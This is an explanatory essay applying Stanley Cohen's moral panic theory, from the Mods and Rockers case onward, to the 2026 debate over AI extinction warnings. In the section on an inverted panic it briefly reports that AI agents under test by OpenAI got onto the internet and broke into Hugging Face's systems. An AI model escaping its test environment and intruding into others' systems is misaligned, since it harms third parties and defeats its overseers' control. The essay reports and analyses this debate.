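# Stanley Cohen's moral panic theory and the debate over AI extinction warnings

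## Cohen's theory and the Mods and Rockers

A moral panic occurs when a society treats a condition, an event or a group of people as a threat to its values and reacts more strongly than the harm warrants. The sociologist Stanley Cohen made the phrase famous. His book *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972) describes how the British press, police, courts and politicians responded to bank-holiday disturbances at seaside resorts between 1964 and 1966, which they blamed on two groups of teenagers, the Mods and the Rockers. The book grew out of a doctoral thesis he wrote in 1967–69, and he later became a professor of sociology at the London School of Economics.

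AI existential risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Some critics now use Cohen's theory, or only his phrase "moral panic", to argue that alarm about this risk is a panic of the kind he described.

Criminologists before Cohen had mostly asked why delinquents misbehave. He belonged to a newer school, which held that no act is deviant in itself. The American sociologist Howard Becker wrote that groups make rules, apply them to particular people and so turn those people into outsiders. Another American, Edwin Lemert, had argued that social control can lead to deviance, as well as the reverse. Cohen set out to show how much that idea could explain by studying the reaction to the Mods and Rockers. He kept the youths' own reasons for fighting in the background, and most of the book shows them only as editors, magistrates and hoteliers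 saw them.

Cohen's definition of a moral panic, on the first page, describes a sequence of events. A condition, episode, person or group emerges, and people come to see it as a "threat to societal values and interests". The mass media present it in stereotyped form. Editors, bishops and politicians rally to defend morality, accredited experts announce their diagnoses and solutions, and the authorities work out ways of coping or, more often, fall back on old ones. The condition then disappears, recedes for a while, or gets worse and becomes more visible. Some panics survive only in folklore, while others lead to changes in the law.

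This definition does not mention exaggeration. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, notes that Cohen did not define "panic" either, and supplies the dictionary sense he clearly had in mind, a sudden and excessive alarm. Cohen addressed the point in his introduction to the third edition, in 2002. He wrote that calling something a moral panic implies that people have exaggerated its extent or importance, either in itself or compared with more serious problems. It does not imply that the thing never happened or that people imagined it, so the label, as Cohen used it, is compatible with a real danger.

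The "folk devils" in Cohen's title are a type of person whom the public treats as the embodiment of the threat. Cohen described a gallery of social types that a society uses to show its members whom to copy and whom to avoid. Folk devils appear in it as "visible reminders of what we should not be". In Britain, the Teddy Boys, with their Edwardian-style clothes, filled this role in the 1950s, and the Mods and Rockers took it over after a cold weekend in Essex.

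### Clacton and after

Clacton is a small resort on the east coast of England. By the 1960s it had long attracted the tougher teenagers of London's East End, though it had little to offer them. Easter Sunday in 1964 was the coldest in eighty years. Shopkeepers were irritable and had few customers, and a rumour spread that cafés and bars were refusing to serve some young people. A few groups scuffled on the pavements and threw stones. Youths on motorbikes and scooters roared up and down, some people broke windows and wrecked beach huts, and one boy fired a starting pistol into the air. The police had too few men and no plan. Cohen acknowledged that the two days were unpleasant, oppressive and sometimes frightening.

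The Mods rode scooters and cared about clothes, while the Rockers rode motorbikes and kept to an older, rougher style. Most members of both groups were working class. At Clacton the two groups had only begun to separate, and the more important conflict was a years-old one between Londoners and locals.

On the Monday every national newspaper except *The Times* led with the story or gave it similar prominence. The *Daily Mirror* ran the headline "Wild Ones Invade Seaside – 97 Arrests", the *Daily Express* reported 97 "Leather Jacket Arrests", and the *Daily Telegraph* described a "Day of Terror". Seven weeks later, over the Whitsun holiday, there were disturbances at Brighton, Margate and Bournemouth. The *Express* wrote that the boys had "smeared the traditional postcard scene with blood and violence". The Margate magistrate, Dr Simpson, called the offenders "Sawdust Caesars", a name that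 remained in use.

Cohen collected the local authorities' estimates of the damage, as the local press reported them, and set them beside the arrests:

| Resort | Holiday in 1964 | Arrests | Estimated damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clacton | Easter | 97 | £513 |
| Bournemouth | Whitsun | 56 | £100 |
| Brighton | Whitsun | 76 | £400 |
| Margate | Whitsun | 64 | £250 |

The figure of 97 in the Clacton headlines was thus correct, but the police charged only 24 of the 97, and about a tenth of those 24 with offences involving violence. Others among the 24 were charged with stealing half a pint of petrol, trying to steal drinks from a vending machine, and fraudulently obtaining sevenpence worth of credit for an ice cream. The recorded violence at Margate over Whitsun, supposedly some of the worst, amounted to little more than two stabbings and a man dropped on to a flower bed. At Brighton, according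 to a 50th-anniversary article in The Conversation, the typical charge was obstructing the police or threatening behaviour.

Cohen also combined the coverage into a composite story and examined each claim. According to the papers, gangs of well-off youths from London had come on motorbikes and scooters to attack holidaymakers and destroy property, and had cost the resorts a fortune in lost trade. He found no structured gangs, only loose crowds in which a few boys from the same district stuck together. Most of the young people had come by train or coach or had hitched a lift. Of the 54 youths charged at Hastings that August whose homes he could trace, 20 came from London or its Middlesex suburbs. In a survey of those convicted at Margate, the young men took home an average of £11 a week. The Clacton offenders had carried about 15 shillings each, three-quarters of a pound, for the whole weekend.

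One anecdote did more than any wage figure to establish the image of the hooligans as rich. A boy fined £75 at Margate told the magistrates that he would write a cheque. Three days later he admitted that he had no bank account and had never signed a cheque. Few papers printed this admission, and at a magistrates' conference in 1968 someone repeated the original story to Cohen as proof that fines had no effect on such people.

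Brighton's *Evening Argus* blamed the "Wild Ones" for lost trade when deckchair hires fell by 8,000 from the previous Whitsun. But the temperature had dropped by 14°F and it had rained overnight. The miniature railway had 2,000 more users than the year before.

The evidence for these corrections is incomplete. Cohen conceded that court records undercount vandalism because most vandals get away. He also acknowledged that nobody could have watched every incident, and he made his own systematic observations on the bank holidays of 1965 and 1966. For the rest he relied on the local press and interviews with reporters, photographers and deckchair attendants, and he checked the reports against one another. But an error in the damage figures would have to be very large to justify the headlines. The damage at Clacton cost about as much as one of the youths convicted at Margate took home in 47 weeks.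 Cohen also reported that there was a hard core, with 23 of the 24 people charged at Clacton having previous convictions. He argued that the papers had exaggerated a real nuisance, and an assistant editor of the *Daily Mirror* admitted within days that the affair had been "a little over-reported".

### The inventory

Cohen called this first media picture of an event the inventory. He thought it shaped what came afterwards more than the event itself did, because most people in an industrial society know about deviance only second-hand and react to the picture. He divided the inventory into three parts.

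Exaggeration and distortion came first, and much of it consisted of small habits of style. One report said that all the dance halls near the seafront had been smashed, though every resident knew there was only one.

The second part, prediction, was the assumption in almost every report that the same thing would happen again. Reporters asked boys about their plans. Two days after Easter Sunday, one told the *Daily Mirror*, "Wait until next Whitsun. Now that will be a real giggle."

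In symbolization, a neutral word or object comes to stand for the threat. "Mod" had referred to a taste in clothes, but it came to mean a delinquent. The hairstyle and the fur-collared anorak then came to mean a Mod, and eventually the anorak alone was enough to provoke hostility. On 18 May 1964 the *Dublin Evening Press* ran the headline "Terror Comes to English Resorts. Mutilated Mod Dead In Park". The dead man was in his early twenties and wore what the paper took for a "mod jacket". He had been stabbed in a park in Birmingham, far from the coast, and passers-by found him before the weekend's disturbances began.

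Easter 1964 was a slow weekend for news, which left room for the story, and Cohen did not attribute the coverage to a conspiracy. Teenagers had caused trouble at the seaside before. Rival groups had fought on the pier at Southend in 1958, and some northern resorts had seen worse trouble than Clacton. Once editors had settled on a frame, reporters fitted later and more ambiguous events into it. In 1966, for example, the *Evening Argus* printed the subheading "Violence" above a report that there had been no violence.

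### A line and a loop

The word "inventory" comes from disaster research, which studies how communities behave in floods, tornadoes and bombing raids. Cohen came across this literature near the end of his work and noticed how closely it matched his material. He condensed the researchers' seven phases (warning, threat, impact, inventory, rescue, remedy and recovery) to four.

In the warning phase, people pick up signs of danger and have to decide whether to believe them. Four days before Whitsun 1964, the *Evening Argus* reported that "Rioting Rockers" were planning a raid on Brighton, and another local paper asked its readers to tell the police if they saw a "little Clacton" developing. Police cancelled leave, and by the August bank holiday the Home Office had a scheme to fly in police reinforcements with the Royal Air Force. In 1966, officers at Clacton carried special walkie-talkies on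 a Mods and Rockers patrol and used them to help two lost little boys.

Impact is the event itself, here the weekend on the beach. Cohen spent one Easter among the crowds at Brighton, dressed roughly like a Mod, and found mostly boredom. Young people drifted about, hoping something would happen. One boy told him that he was bored at home, so it made a change to be bored at Brighton.

In Cohen's sequence, the impact is followed by an inventory, when survivors of a disaster such as a flood take stock and other people read about it in the newspapers. The next stage is the reaction, which for Cohen included everything from editorials to legislation. A Brighton MP who had been away for the weekend told the Commons that the town felt as though an earthquake had struck it. Commentators said that it was "not only this" and linked the fights to pregnant schoolgirls, long hair and marches against nuclear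 weapons. *Moral Panic Analysis* (Critcher, 2008) attributes two changes in the law to the episode. Parliament toughened a drugs bill it was already considering, and it passed a new law on criminal damage as a direct response.

Campaigners drove part of this reaction. Cohen called them moral entrepreneurs, Becker's term for people or groups who campaign to have something recognised and treated as a wrong. His best example was a hotel owner he called Geoffrey Blake, in a resort he called Beachside. After some trouble at Easter 1966, no worse than in earlier years, Blake called a public meeting. About four hundred people came, and their most popular suggestion was to bring back the birch. A committee of about thirty formed and sent a deputation to meet the mayor and the Chief Constable in private. Blake feared for his bookings, but he also spoke of mob rule and of a disease running through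 the country. The next holiday was quiet, and Blake apologised to Cohen because he had come a long way and would see no trouble. Becker had noticed that moral entrepreneurs are in an awkward position because they must claim both that their methods work and that the problem is getting worse.

The disaster model fits well enough up to this point, but it does not allow for the reaction to affect what happens next. Cohen built the rest of his theory on this one failure. In a disaster, warning leads to impact and impact to reaction, and the sequence ends there. A warning can reduce the damage from a hurricane by getting people out of its path, but nothing people say affects the hurricane itself or the next one. People who break rules, by contrast, read the papers and meet the police, and how others respond to them can change what they do next. The reaction can therefore feed into the next warning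 and the next impact. A newspaper that tells a town to look out for a little Clacton, for example, may help to produce one.

Cohen based the circular part of his theory on the criminologist Leslie Wilkins's model of deviancy amplification, a feedback loop in which the reaction to rule-breaking produces more of it. The loop starts with an act of deviance, which may be as minor as dressing oddly. Society decides that the act deserves attention and punishes it. The punishment cuts the offenders off from conventional life. They begin to think of themselves as deviant, join others in the same position, and break more rules, which brings more punishment. The loop doesn't always continue, because offenders can ignore the label or stop breaking rules. Cohen complained that Wilkins had not explained why one step should lead to the next.

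Cohen tried to explain this using evidence from the beaches. The crowds at Clacton had hardly been divided into Mods and Rockers, but newspapers repeated the story of two warring gangs until later crowds sorted themselves that way. Police reinforced the division by keeping the two groups apart. Only a quarter of the convicted youths in the Margate survey said they had gone there expecting trouble, but all of them expected it at the gatherings that followed. Officers also tended to find the trouble they expected. Whitsun 1965 at Brighton was so wet and quiet that the Chief Constable praised the young people's behaviour, yet his men made more than 110 arrests, largely on charges such as obstruction that depended heavily on an officer's judgement. One constable arrested a boy who was sheltering from the rain for moving too slowly out of a bus shelter, because the constable had heard that the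 shelter was a trouble spot. As relations with the police worsened, the crowds went from knocking off policemen's helmets in 1964 to throwing stones by August 1965.

Cohen described a second loop within the reaction itself, in which magistrates and newspapers responded to each other. In each round they raised their estimate of the threat and called for stronger measures, which were then taken as evidence that the threat was serious. This loop could run "almost independent of the deviance". Cohen's evidence for it is much better than for the first loop, because speeches, editorials and police plans leave written records.

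### Five elements and a weak link

Later writers wanted a checklist. The sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda drew one up in 1994, and most studies since have used it. Critcher sets out its five elements:

- Concern is a heightened level of worry about the behaviour of some group and its consequences. Opinion polls, press coverage and lobbying give a measure of it.
- Hostility is open enmity towards that group as a danger to respectable society. This is the element that produces folk devils.
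- Consensus means that at least a sizeable part of society agrees that the threat is real and serious and that the group is to blame. It need not be unanimous, and organised opponents can dispute it.
- Disproportionality is the claim that concern is out of proportion to the actual harm or risk. Goode and Ben-Yehuda thought that the whole concept rests on it, though it is hard to measure.
- Volatility is the tendency of a panic to erupt suddenly and fade. The same issue may come back, but no single panic lasts.

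The Mods and Rockers case clearly meets four of these criteria, but the evidence for consensus is weaker than most accounts suggest. Cohen interviewed 133 magistrates, headmasters, doctors, councillors and other prominent local people in a London borough. Fewer than half saw the disturbances as a threat on the scale that the press had described. About 40 per cent thought that the media had exaggerated the events, another 41 per cent blamed publicity for part of what had happened, and six of the 133 considered the coverage accurate. Cohen warned that the sample was small and better informed than most. Still, agreement seems to have existed mainly among those who wrote the editorials and made the speeches.

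Garland thinks the checklist leaves out two things that were essential for Cohen: the moral dimension, with its soul-searching about what has become of us, and the conviction that the offence is a symptom of wider decay. Without them, he argues, one loses sight of people's underlying fear in a moral panic, that an established way of life is in danger.

Deviancy amplification is, understandably, not among the five elements. Critcher observes that Cohen's data showed a clear pattern in the reaction but gave much less proof of its effects on the youths. When asked where they had got the idea of going to Margate, 82.3 per cent of the convicted sample said from friends, 2.9 per cent from newspapers and 2.9 per cent from television. An unchecked feedback loop would suggest that the disturbances should have kept growing, but there was less intimidation of holidaymakers in 1965 and 1966 than in 1964,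 and the disturbances then petered out. Cohen acknowledged in his last chapter that sociologists of his school had been too eager to overlook the possibility that police harassment sometimes deters people.

In a new introduction in 2002, Cohen went further and wrote that the book's "weakest link" was between the moral panic and the folk devils. He still held that panics create folk devils in the sense that they lead people to apply the label to more acts and more people. But he now called the stronger claim, that media coverage literally causes more misbehaviour, a "thin idea". It depended on a psychology of triggers, contagion and suggestibility, which he found much less plausible than later accounts in which coverage raises or lowers the point at which people notice an act and judge it to be wrong.

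## The case that AI extinction alarm is a moral panic

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. In a thread on X he accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that two of Coxon's senior colleagues backed him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

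The story spread quickly, and within weeks several writers were calling the reaction a panic. Most of them used the word in its everyday sense, to mean fear out of proportion to its cause. A critic who invokes Cohen also has to identify the moral entrepreneurs and the folk devil, and show that the first reports distorted what had happened.

### An inverted panic

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) make the fullest attempt at this argument in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*. They argue that alarm about AI follows Cohen's sequence, at least on the surface. News reports present AI as an imminent catastrophe, the public gets a single thing to fear, and people demand exceptional measures. One of their examples is the headline "We have started losing control of AI. It's time to shut it down".

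Luccioni and LaCroix describe two departures from Cohen's pattern, which they call an inversion. Cohen's moral entrepreneurs were outsiders to the group they condemned, such as the hotelier who wanted the Mods and Rockers kept out of his resort. The main promoters of catastrophic AI risk, they say, are the chief executives, chief scientists and big investors of the companies that build the technology. The target also differs, since folk devils have usually been real people with little power, while the threat here is an imagined superhuman, human-like version of the software that the same companies sell.

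Much of their paper concerns the word "AI". People use it for chatbots, statistical models, data centres and superintelligent machines that do not exist, and often switch between these meanings without noticing. Alarm about "AI" therefore makes many different products look like one creature with a will of its own. Luccioni and LaCroix think this suits the companies, and that protesters can strengthen the impression without meaning to. They mention vandals who painted "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on the walls of Mila, a research institute in Montréal, and marchers whose placards show killer robots.

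The weak part of the argument is disproportionality, which Luccioni and LaCroix support mainly by calling the extinction scenarios speculative. They also do not say which incident set off the panic. The obvious candidate occurred in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Luccioni and LaCroix discuss this incident, but to argue that talk of "rogue" agents made a corporate security failure look like a quirk of the technology. That complaint about OpenAI is reasonable, but if this is a panic, a real break-in occurred near its start.

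The inversion may be less new than they suggest. Garland recalls work by Angela McRobbie and Sarah Thornton (1995) on acid house, dance music that became popular at raves in the late 1980s. Record producers tried hard to provoke a moral panic about the drug Ecstasy at these parties because it brought them free publicity. Garland sees the same tactic of shocking parents to sell records to their children throughout the history of rock, from Elvis Presley to Marilyn Manson.

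People who profit from something have stirred up fear of it before. The precedent is imperfect because the producers were exploiting a fear that other people felt, whereas Hubinger and Coxon say they feel it themselves. The precedent also leaves open how dangerous the thing is, since the risks of ecstasy didn't depend on who gained from the headlines.

### The sales pitch

Coxon anticipated the charge of publicity-seeking and wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, answers in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be sincere and still work as an advertisement. He reasons that companies with enormous valuations must appear to sell enormously powerful products, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. Such a technology could presumably also do routine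 work, such as handling a customer's email. The timing supports his argument, because Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that Nolan reports could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was preparing its own offering.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, thinks the pitch was aimed at regulators. He contrasts AI with tobacco. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and agreed to say that the evidence of harm was incomplete and more research was needed, a defence that other industries later copied. Even the nuclear industry always played down the chance of a disaster. AI executives have instead talked up a future catastrophe, which in Kayser-Bril's view makes present harms look small and makes the companies look like the only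 people able to control their creations. He notes that some executives, including Elon Musk, called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 and that none of them observed it.

The contrast with tobacco can support the opposite conclusion. If companies almost never advertise that their products might kill everyone, AI executives who do so may have found a new way to promote their products, or they may sincerely believe the warning.

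The idea's history also counts against the view that the industry made it up. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) traces part of it to 1965, when I. J. Good described a machine that could improve its own intelligence and so set off a runaway process. By 2008 Steve Omohundro had argued that a machine with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself and gather resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the best-known book-length warning, in 2014. All three warnings predate OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021.

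Some of the people giving warnings have also left the companies that were said to profit from them. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, resigned from Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers. Coxon left Anthropic only weeks before its expected share sale. Swoboda and colleagues add that whistleblowers alleged in a 2024 complaint to the American financial regulator that OpenAI had used agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks. A company that wanted its staff to spread alarm would have little reason to use such agreements, though it might still want to control who spoke.

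These replies refute the claim that the companies invented the fear to sell software. They are less effective against Serazio, who argues that the warnings help sales whether or not anyone intends it, and who grants that the risks can be real. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in October 2026, the science writer Philip Ball suggests that the industry has promoted a myth of its own genius so successfully that it now believes it. On that account, the companies' sincerity does not answer the criticism. But these arguments explain only why the alarm spreads and who gains from it. They don't show that the warnings are false, since a company can also profit from a true warning.

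### Muggers and data centres

Luccioni and LaCroix draw on *Policing the Crisis* (1978), by the cultural theorist Stuart Hall and colleagues, to explain more than a marketing advantage. The book is about the British panic of the 1970s over "mugging", or street robbery, in which young black men in the inner cities became the folk devils. Hall and his colleagues argued that the country's deeper troubles lay elsewhere, and that fear of the mugger gave an anxious public a visible culprit and won support for harsher policing. As Garland summarises it, the panic began a drift towards a "law and order society".

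According to this displacement thesis, a visible threat draws away anger that would otherwise fall on a structural problem. For Luccioni and LaCroix, the visible threat is the superintelligent machine rather than the mugger, and the structural problems include strained electricity grids, water use, surveillance, the taking of other people's data and the treatment of workers. Debate over whether a future system might escape human control diverts public attention from who owns the data and who gets the money. It also turns the dispute into an engineering problem, and the experts on that problem work for the AI companies. The remedies may suit the companies as well, since a large laboratory can afford licences and costly compliance procedures that a small competitor cannot.

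Garland reports the criminologist Paul Rock's objection that arguments of this type often fail to prove that the background anxieties exist, or that those anxieties produced the panic. Luccioni and LaCroix do show that the anxieties exist. They cite polls in which most Americans oppose new data centres, and temporary halts to construction in places as far apart as New York and Thailand. But this evidence is hard to reconcile with the claim that extinction talk displaces anger about data centres. They describe opposition to data centres as one of the most bipartisan issues of the November 2026 midterm elections, which came two months after Coxon's resignation. Even if extinction talk was diverting some of the anger, much of it remained.

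Swoboda and colleagues examined the more general complaint that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. They used newspaper articles and blog posts to reconstruct it as a formal argument. The first premise is that this talk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy while they argue for self-regulation, allows companies to steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not yet exist. The second premise is that these effects distract people from present harms. For each effect, they asked whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

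They found little support for the distraction claim at most of these points. Investment in generative AI had grown nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than warnings of doom do. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models and signed several on current problems such as deepfakes. Executives have dominated policy debates in many industries, usually while playing down risks. Citing earlier work by Grunewald, they add that public interest in AI ethics and funding for organisations in that field held steady or rose as talk of extinction grew. They conclude that the claim is "largely unsupported".

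The paper acknowledges some trade-offs. Someone worried about bias might spend money on cleaning a model's training data, while someone worried about extinction might think that money wasted. There are also reasons to be cautious about the paper. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. The paper's evidence also predates the much louder alarm of 2026, and steady interest in AI ethics does not show how much interest there would have been without competition from extinction warnings.

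Kayser-Bril gives a more specific example from Brussels. He reports that a 2021 European Commission document did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction warning and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. The order of events fits his theory but does not establish that the speech, or the fear behind it, led to the weaker law.

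### The headlines of September 2026

Coxon's resignation makes a good trial of Cohen's inventory, because readers can compare the headlines with what the articles underneath them reported.

Exaggerated headlines are easy to find. IBTimes UK headlined an article *'Everyone Dead'* (2026) but wrote in the summary that there was no evidence that today's AI could seize control by itself. Maxwell (2026) put Hubinger's view that current risks are low in the summary rather than the headline, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans' Within 10 Years*, although the headline also understated his figure, which was more than 10 per cent. Leong (2026) wrongly called Coxon a safety researcher in the headline *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*. Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a vast quantity of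 text, as Leong explained in the article.

Other headlines supplied the prediction. TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human Race* (2026) carried a second headline promising to tell readers "How Much Time We Have!!!" Coxon had told the programme there was a 10 per cent chance of extinction within ten years if the companies did not get things in check. *AI insider warns humanity could be extinct by end of decade* (2026), an editorial in the South African newspaper The Citizen, likewise left the condition that nobody slows development down out of its headline and put it in the summary. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) promised nine experts who thought that AI "Could Kill Us All Very Soon".

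Symbolization appears in headlines that use "robots" and "apocalypse", words that readers already associate with films. Coxon was talking about software, but TMZ's editors turned it into robots. A day earlier, they had used "Rogue Robots" for OpenAI's agents, which are also programs. "Apocalypse" appeared in Zeteo's headline and in the headline of Brown's (2026) report, *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*.

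A few headlines chosen because they were vivid cannot show how common such distortions were, and other outlets, including *Fortune*, quoted Coxon accurately. The comparison with 1964 also fails in more serious ways.

The most lurid words often came from the people issuing the warning. "Kill all humans" was Hubinger's phrase and "the end of the decade" was Coxon's. According to CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), Coxon also said that the development of AI did not look very different from "Terminator". Reporters in 1964 added a forecast to their descriptions of broken windows, whereas the news in 2026 was the forecast itself. Cohen could therefore use damage figures to show that the danger at Clacton had been exaggerated, but comparing a headline with Coxon's thread can show only that the warning was distorted, not that the danger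 was exaggerated.

The people closest to the events also reacted differently. Most of the prominent Londoners Cohen interviewed were less alarmed than the press, whereas at Anthropic, if Marks is right, alarm increases with seniority. Critics can reply that senior staff share a set of beliefs and have money at stake, but they cannot explain this alarm as a fear that a distant public learned from reporters.

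It is also hard to find a folk devil. In Cohen's cases, hostility fell on the people who were supposedly the threat, but here much of it fell on Jacob Coxon, who was warning about one. The Information labelled him a "doomsayer" in the title of its article *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) described attempts to destroy Coxon's reputation, including false accounts of his career and an unsupported story that he was a Democratic operative. The business commentator Scott Galloway accused him of catastrophizing and "techno-narcissism", a criticism Coxon accepted as fair, according to TMZ.

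### Panic in the looser sense

Marcus's argument is about priorities and does not depend on Cohen's theory, nor does he claim that AI is safe. He told viewers of Coxon's television interview with Anderson Cooper that they need not worry about extinction by 2030. He also wrote that some of what Coxon said was true and some speculative, that AI carries "many real risks", and that a constant focus on the end of the world had made matters worse. A few weeks later he gave his own warning on television. *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reports his view that AI will cause deaths and that self-regulation will not prevent them.

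Ball calls the episode "the current panic" and finds it odd that a junior researcher set it off by repeating what others had said for years. (Marcus thought it absurd to call Coxon entry-level.) Ball's main argument is that journalists defer to the makers of a technology because they assume the makers must know best about its dangers. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball's argument is close to Cohen's interest in accredited experts. It is also a fair point about interviewing, since skill at building a system does not by itself make someone good at forecasting its effect on the world.

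Lind's *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* (2026) is mainly about law, although the magazine UnHerd filed it under "Moral panics". Lind opens by arguing that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with whatever threats AI brings. He argues that there is no "one" AI to regulate, only tools with different uses in medicine, defence or commerce. Luccioni and LaCroix also doubt that "AI" names a single thing and want to put existing regulation to new use, but they blame the industry for the alarm, while Lind wants to spare the industry a rushed new regulatory regime.

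An older version of the argument appeared in May 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, in Grady and Castro's *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*. They described a "Tech Panic Cycle" with four stages: Trusting Beginnings, Rising Panic, Deflating Fears and Moving On. This is a technology panic, which needs no folk devil. In their account, campaigners exaggerate the dangers of an invention, partly because alarm attracts funding, and threatened industries, politicians and journalists join in. The fear then fades as the public gets used to the technology. They placed generative AI in the second stage and advised legislators to hold off until the hysteria had passed.

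They blame campaigners and older industries, while Luccioni and LaCroix's later paper blames the AI companies. Their forecast that the fear would fade has also done poorly so far. AI spread into offices, schools and homes over the next three years, yet the fear of extinction was louder in September 2026 than when they wrote. They could answer that the peak has merely come late, but they based their cycle on printed books, recorded sound and cinema. The fiercest critics of those inventions turned out to be wrong, so a cycle drawn from them could only end with the fear fading.

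## The reply that some dismissed warnings were right

In his 2002 introduction, Cohen wrote that sociologists should expose under-reaction (apathy, denial and indifference) as well as over-reaction. He complained that the news media fall easily into conventional panics but refuse to sustain one about torture or massacres in distant places. He wrote that a footballer's injured ankle gets more coverage than a political massacre.

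He distinguished three forms of denial. In literal denial, people say nothing happened. In interpretative denial, they admit that something happened but say it was not what others think. In implicatory denial, they accept the facts but say that what happened was not really bad or was justified. When a government is accused of a massacre, for example, its spokesmen may say that nobody died, that the dead were soldiers who fell in battle, or that the army had no choice.

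Cohen wrote that his own politics meant encouraging "something like moral panics" about atrocities and political suffering. He wondered whether campaigners could overcome public indifference to cruelty by recreating the conditions of the Mods and Rockers panic, including the exaggeration. That would be risky, since one of his guesses about why panics end was that campaigners raise one false alarm too many.

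Brisman and South (2015) have since used these ideas to defend warnings, applying them to organised climate contrarianism in *New "Folk Devils," Denials and Climate Change*. But calling a view "denial" or "panic" cannot settle a dispute about danger. Cohen noticed that people who call a reaction a moral panic often accept that the problem exists and dispute its meaning, just as deniers do. His own account of Clacton has the form of interpretative denial, because it accepts that there was trouble but disputes how the newspapers described it. Luccioni and LaCroix's reading of the July 2026 break-in as a corporate security failure has the same form. Cohen supported his account with court records and damage estimates, and any other sceptic needs evidence of the same quality.

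Serious wrongs can also fail to cause a panic. In 1993 a group of white youths stabbed Stephen Lawrence, a black 18-year-old, to death at a London bus stop, and a judicial inquiry later found institutional racism in the police. Cohen thought the case had most of the ingredients of a moral panic. But the police were too powerful to serve as folk devils, and right-wing newspapers dismissed the inquiry's findings as exaggerated, with methods he said could have come from a manual on preventing moral panics.

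### The argument from past false alarms

Critics of AI alarm can accept all this and still argue from history. James A. Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, does so bluntly in his essay *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. He calls AI "the latest in a series of panics" and says all the others proved wrong. In 1964 *The New Republic* announced an age of famine, but obesity became widespread instead. Writers in the early 1970s thought the earth could not sustain 4 billion people, and it now has 8 billion. In 2019 a pundit predicted the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions, but Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years.

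The argument is strongest as a warning that persuasive predictions can be wrong. People who predicted famine had data, credentials and a simple argument that limited farmland could not feed a growing population. A reader in 1970 who could find no mistake in their reasoning would still have been wrong to believe them. Likewise, a reader today who cannot refute the case for AI extinction should not conclude that it is probably right. Lewis also argues that false alarms are common because frightening stories attract larger audiences than happy ones, and companies and commentators exploit this. He thinks false alarms do harm, because exaggerated fear leads to rules that stifle economies and hurt poorer people more than elites.

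His examples don't all support him. A pandemic did arrive soon after the 2019 prediction, though the pundit was wrong about its size. (The figure of 7 million covers reported deaths, and estimates that include unreported ones are at least twice as high.) Lewis also makes an exception for nuclear war, which he says posed a real existential threat once countries had put thousands of warheads on long-range missiles. That war never happened, but if people were right to fear it, a catastrophe's failure to arrive does not prove that the alarm about it was a panic.

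### Mad cow disease

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease of cattle. It became an epidemic in Britain because the industry put animal protein into cattle feed. By the late 1980s people wanted to know whether they could catch it from beef.

Officials mostly said no. According to The Independent's *How one cow's death led to an epidemic*, the Southwood Report of 1989 was reassuring about the risk to adults, though it advised against using offal in baby food and warned that "if we are wrong we are very wrong". The government banned various cattle organs from human food that year. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, fed his young daughter a beefburger at an agricultural fair to show his confidence in British beef, and the Chief Medical Officer declared beef safe. Also that year, the first cat died of a feline form of the disease.

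On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably passed to humans. Ten young people had developed a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), which destroys the brain and is always fatal. Annual deaths peaked at 28 in 2000. The national surveillance unit's *Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease in the UK (By Calendar Year)* (NCJDRSU, 2025) lists 178 vCJD deaths up to February 2025, the last in 2016.

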